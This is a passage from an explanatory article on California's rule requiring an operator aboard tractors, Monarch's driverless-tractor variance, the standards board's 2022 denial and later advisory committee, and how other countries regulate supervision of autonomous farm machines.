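The variance gave Monarch a reason to keep people away from its tractors, because the company could move to the next stage only if it had no close calls, incidents, injuries or accidents. But one honest report of a worker jumping clear could then have held up the experiment, even though Cal/OSHA needed reports like that most. A better design would have required Monarch to investigate each close call and fix the cause, but would not have required a clean record to move to the next stage.

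The experiment also excluded some of the terrain where a driver is most at risk. The variance barred driverless work on the sloping parts of the Wente vineyard, although Monarch promoted a tilt sensor that shuts the tractor off before it rolls over.

### The 4–3 vote

In December 2021, soon after the experiment began, Monarch petitioned the board to change the rule for everyone. Its proposal included several of the variance's conditions, including the trial stages, signs, stop buttons and 7-foot limit.

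The board received conflicting advice. Berg recommended refusal. Monarch had reported 590 hours of autonomous work, 40,498 detections of people and no injuries, but Berg considered this too little to show that the tractor was as safe as one with an operator. The number of detections is less impressive than it looks because, at 69 an hour, the tractor was probably counting the same people repeatedly.

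In *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, Kernazitskas (2022), an engineer on the board's staff, advised the board to set up an advisory committee. Kernazitskas thought the rule might be ambiguous because a driverless tractor's controls may be on a laptop or phone, so a person holding the phone could be "at the controls" from across the field. However, Kernazitskas noted that the next sentence of the rule refers to positions "on the vehicle", which counts against this reading.

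Tim Bucher, chief executive of Agtonomy, which automates orchard and vineyard tractors, argued in 2025 that the artificial intelligence should count as the operator (Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025)). Kernazitskas had already found it reasonable to assume that "operator" in the rule means a person.

On 16 June 2022 the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board voted 4–3 to deny the petition. It decided that the rule was clear and that writing a new one would be premature until Monarch's experiment was complete. It told its staff to follow the experiment's progress.

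The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Public Meeting and Business Meeting* (2022), a transcript, records the members' reasons. The two labour representatives and the members for occupational safety and occupational health voted to deny. Dave Harrison, a labour member, distrusted Monarch's clean record because the vineyards' workers had no union, and immigrant workers without one are the least likely to report a hazard. Laura Stock, the safety member, did not oppose the technology but wanted the data before a committee met.

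Both management representatives and the public member voted the other way. Chris Laszcz-Davis argued that a committee should help decide what data to collect, rather than wait for the results. This was the stronger argument, since Cal/OSHA had already found that the experiment was not testing what it was meant to. A committee with farmworkers on it might have noticed the problem with penalising close calls.

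Jake Winters of Monarch said the board's reasoning was circular. The board wanted to wait for the experiment to finish, but the experiment would end only when the board ruled on a permanent variance, the state adopted a new regulation, or the five years ran out in August 2026. Winters overstated the problem, because the board had asked for regular updates and could have acted on them earlier. But it did not specify a date or an amount of data that would be enough.

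### Empty fields and small robots

The board later rejected several requests for a committee. At one hearing, members criticised manufacturers for having no worker safety data specific to California's farms, according to Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA*.

In 2024, the governor appointed a new board chair, Joseph Alioto, and a new head of Cal/OSHA, Debra Lee. In an August memo, Lee dropped the agency's opposition to driverless farm vehicles. She allowed them where no workers are in the danger zone and suggested small, slow machines as the next step. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* gives her limits as less than 500 pounds, less than 20 horsepower and no more than 2 mph.

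Light, slow machines are less likely to crush somebody. A 9,000-pound tractor and sprayer at 4 mph has 72 times the kinetic energy of a 500-pound robot at 2 mph. But the limits don't reduce the danger from a mower's blades, and they exclude nearly everything growers want to use. Monarch's tractor has 40 horsepower, and Agtonomy's system is for tractors of at least 45. *Flash Report*, from the trade newsletter Cal-OSHA Reporter, says the conditions are probably impossible to meet. Data from such small machines would also be little help in judging whether a full-size tractor can stop in time.

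Permission to work in empty fields is more useful because it covers most large-scale tillage, as well as spraying, when people should stay out anyway. Little told *Rice Farming* magazine that the memo gave farmers some clarity, but that many jobs need people nearby.

The permission also leaves unclear whether an employee may supervise from the field. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes six battery-powered robots that treat 200 acres of vines near Hopland with ultraviolet light at night, while a person in the field controls them. The county's agricultural commissioner, Angela Godwin, understands that a field without employees is not a "place of employment" and that the rule therefore does not apply there, but Cal/OSHA had not confirmed her reading. If the person controlling the robots is an employee, however, the field is not strictly without employees. A test based on the danger zone would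 resolve this by letting the supervisor stand well clear of the robots.

### Four options and no decision

In November 2024 the board finally ordered an advisory committee and a plan for collecting data. The committee had 26 members from unions, worker groups, farm organisations, manufacturers, universities and state agencies. It met three times in 2025, ending with a demonstration in Salinas in August. The board's staff then set out four options, which Agri-Pulse describes:

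| Option | What it would change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines only | Light, slow, low-powered machines could work near people | Leaves out ordinary tractors |
| Supervised testing | A safety driver or nearby observer would be present during tests | Needs a rule for when testing ends |
| Approval of each machine | Cal/OSHA would review every type before sale, and makers would report accidents and near misses | Could overwhelm the agency |
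| No new rule | Companies would keep applying for variances | Slow, and only Monarch had obtained one |

Staff based the supervised testing loosely on California's permits for self-driving cars. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that the latest version of those permits, from April 2026, requires 50,000 miles of testing per phase for light road vehicles. A tractor at 3.1 mph would need about 16,000 hours to cover that distance, so a farm version should count hours or, better still, encounters with people.

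In theory, approving each machine individually would protect workers most, and Cal-OSHA Reporter says staff recommended this for machines used near workers. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers warned that hundreds of applications could overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Giving each design a general approval, and reviewing it again only when an update affects safety, would reduce that load. Several industry speakers preferred no new rule, as long as the state made better use of existing tools. Alioto said the board would not decide soon.

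Monarch was failing, and in November 2025 it gave notice that it was laying off 97 workers in Livermore. Cal/OSHA said afterwards that the two vineyards' variances remained in place for the time being and that it was evaluating variances for two other companies. Monarch's variance was due to expire on 6 August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

At the end of August 2026, section 3441(b) was unchanged. The board had not opened a formal rulemaking, and none of its agendas since January had included driverless farm equipment, according to The Mendocino Voice. The committee had not met for a year. The board's next meeting was due on 17 September.

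### The arguments on each side

Worker advocates have a good argument for keeping an operator aboard. Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation told the board in 2022 that people and sensors fail in different ways, so the safest tractor has both. For example, if sensors miss 1 person in 100 and an attentive driver misses 1 in 20, together they would miss 1 in 2,000, provided their failures are unrelated. The benefit shrinks if automation makes the driver complacent, but even a driver who missed half the people would lower the combined rate to 1 in 200, half that of the sensors alone.

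Anne Katten of the CRLA Foundation, which represents rural workers, said California's crops need far more people on foot than Midwestern grain does. Wheat fields are usually empty, but someone picking grapes may fall in front of a tractor. Katten also said farms can have electric tractors and precise weeding tools without removing the driver.

Underreporting is an equally serious concern. Most farmworkers have no union, and those who fear losing their jobs may not report that a tractor came too close. The variance tried to address this by letting Cal/OSHA visit unannounced and interview workers in private. That helps, but workers who expect to return next season may still say little. Automatic records of close calls do not depend on workers to report them, but they leave out people the sensors fail to detect. Including farms with union representation, as several board members wanted, would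 have been an easy improvement.

Growers and manufacturers reply that the driver is also a worker who needs protection. Monarch Tractor's *Petition 596* (2021) argues that autonomous operation keeps drivers out of rollovers and lets workers avoid fields during spraying. It adds that about 80% of rollover deaths involve experienced operators, so more training may not prevent them. Kernazitskas agreed that when the operator is the only person there, removing them from noise, heat and chemicals is the most effective kind of protection.

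These arguments mostly concern different situations. A driver spraying an orchard with nobody else around is exposed to danger and protects nobody, but a driver passing a picking crew may save somebody's life. The 2024 memo reflects this difference and already gives growers much of the benefit they claim for driverless spraying. Their remaining case rests on jobs with people nearby, where their evidence is weakest.

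Unions also worry about lost jobs, and manufacturers want to sell tractors. These motives give both sides reasons to prefer a particular answer to how much data is enough, but they don't make the safety arguments wrong.

### Whether the rule blocks its own evidence

Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from California workplaces, and "that data cannot be collected under existing law". This is true of only some of the data. The table shows what a farm could collect under the rule as Cal/OSHA interprets it.

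| Evidence | Without a variance in California | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| How often the sensors miss people | Yes, with a driver aboard who records each miss | Useful if the crop and light are similar |
| How reliably the tractor works alone | Yes, in empty fields | Yes |
| How workers behave around an empty tractor | No | Only from farms with similar crews |
| Whether a remote supervisor notices problems | Partly, with staged faults in empty fields | Yes, if the screen and workload are similar |

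The rule in the first row weakens Miiller's argument most. It requires an operator at the controls but does not forbid the tractor to steer, detect people and brake by itself while the operator watches. A manufacturer could run such a tractor beside pickers for a whole season and record every person it failed to detect. The operator would have to stay alert, and a second observer would make the count more reliable.

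People might behave differently around a tractor with no driver, perhaps standing too close because they trust it. The only way to find out is to run driverless tractors near people, which requires a variance in California.

The law allows variances, but they are slow to get. Monarch's took 19 months to negotiate. Agtonomy applied in January 2025, and Cal/OSHA was still evaluating two companies' variances after Monarch's layoffs that November. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, told the board that young companies raise money on 18-month timelines and may not survive a year's wait for permission. Stavros Vougioukas, who studies farm robots at the University of California, Davis, suggested in 2022 that a committee write a template variance for other companies to use. This seems the best solution, because it would allow trials on more farms without lifting the requirement for every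 farm at once. Vougioukas also thought that Monarch's petition was too vague to guarantee a minimum level of safety.

Other states can supply part of the missing evidence. At the 2022 hearing, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers cited 18 machines used for seeding, spraying and spreading that had worked 8,000 hours over 69,000 acres. Those hours can show how often a machine breaks down or leaves its path, but its speaker did not report how often the machines encountered people. Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards proxy data in autonomous agriculture* mentions Carnegie Mellon research in a Florida orange grove, which is a closer match for a vineyard. The research tested how well autonomous tractors followed their paths and detected obstacles.

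John Shutske, a farm safety specialist, told the committee that the main issue was whether people trusted the data, not where it came from. Unions are more likely to trust a trial if they help design it and can see the failures. If driverless mowers already work in California's parks and on its campuses, the state could also look at their records. These would include encounters with untrained people, though on smoother ground and with fewer leaves in the way.

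### Who has to watch in other countries

Japan, Britain and Australia have guidelines or codes of practice for driverless farm machines, but none has a general rule like California's. Japan's agriculture ministry first issued safety guidelines in 2017. They provide for a person who watches the robot from inside or beside the field and can stop it remotely, which is close to the second stage of Monarch's experiment.

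Britain's BS 8646, which BSI published in 2023, is a code of practice for using autonomous machines in farming and horticulture. In Australia, organisations representing grain growers and machinery makers wrote a code for field machines with autonomous functions. Both codes are guidance, and the binding duties come from workplace law, which requires businesses to keep people safe so far as is reasonably practicable.

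| Rule or guidance | Who watches, and from where | Power to stop the machine |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 3441(b) | An operator at controls on the machine | Controls within the operator's reach |
| California, furrow-guided machines | An operator within 10 feet of the controls | Brake and throttle within easy reach |
| Monarch's variance, second stage | An operator on site, by video | Remote stop, plus buttons on the tractor |
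| Japan, ministry guidelines | A person in or beside the field | Remote stop |
| Britain, work equipment law | The employer decides | A remote-controlled machine must stop by itself when it leaves control range |
| Australia, model safety regulations | The business decides | The business must control access to automatically powered machines, for example by isolating the area or using sensors that detect people |

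The British and Australian approach lets a farmer supervise machines differently in a closed barley field than around a crew of pickers, without applying for an exemption, but it also leaves more to the farmer's judgement. A worker or inspector in California can see at once whether somebody is at the controls. It is much harder to check from the edge of a field whether a supervisor with a tablet is paying enough attention, so a flexible rule needs clear records of who was supervising each machine and what else they were doing.
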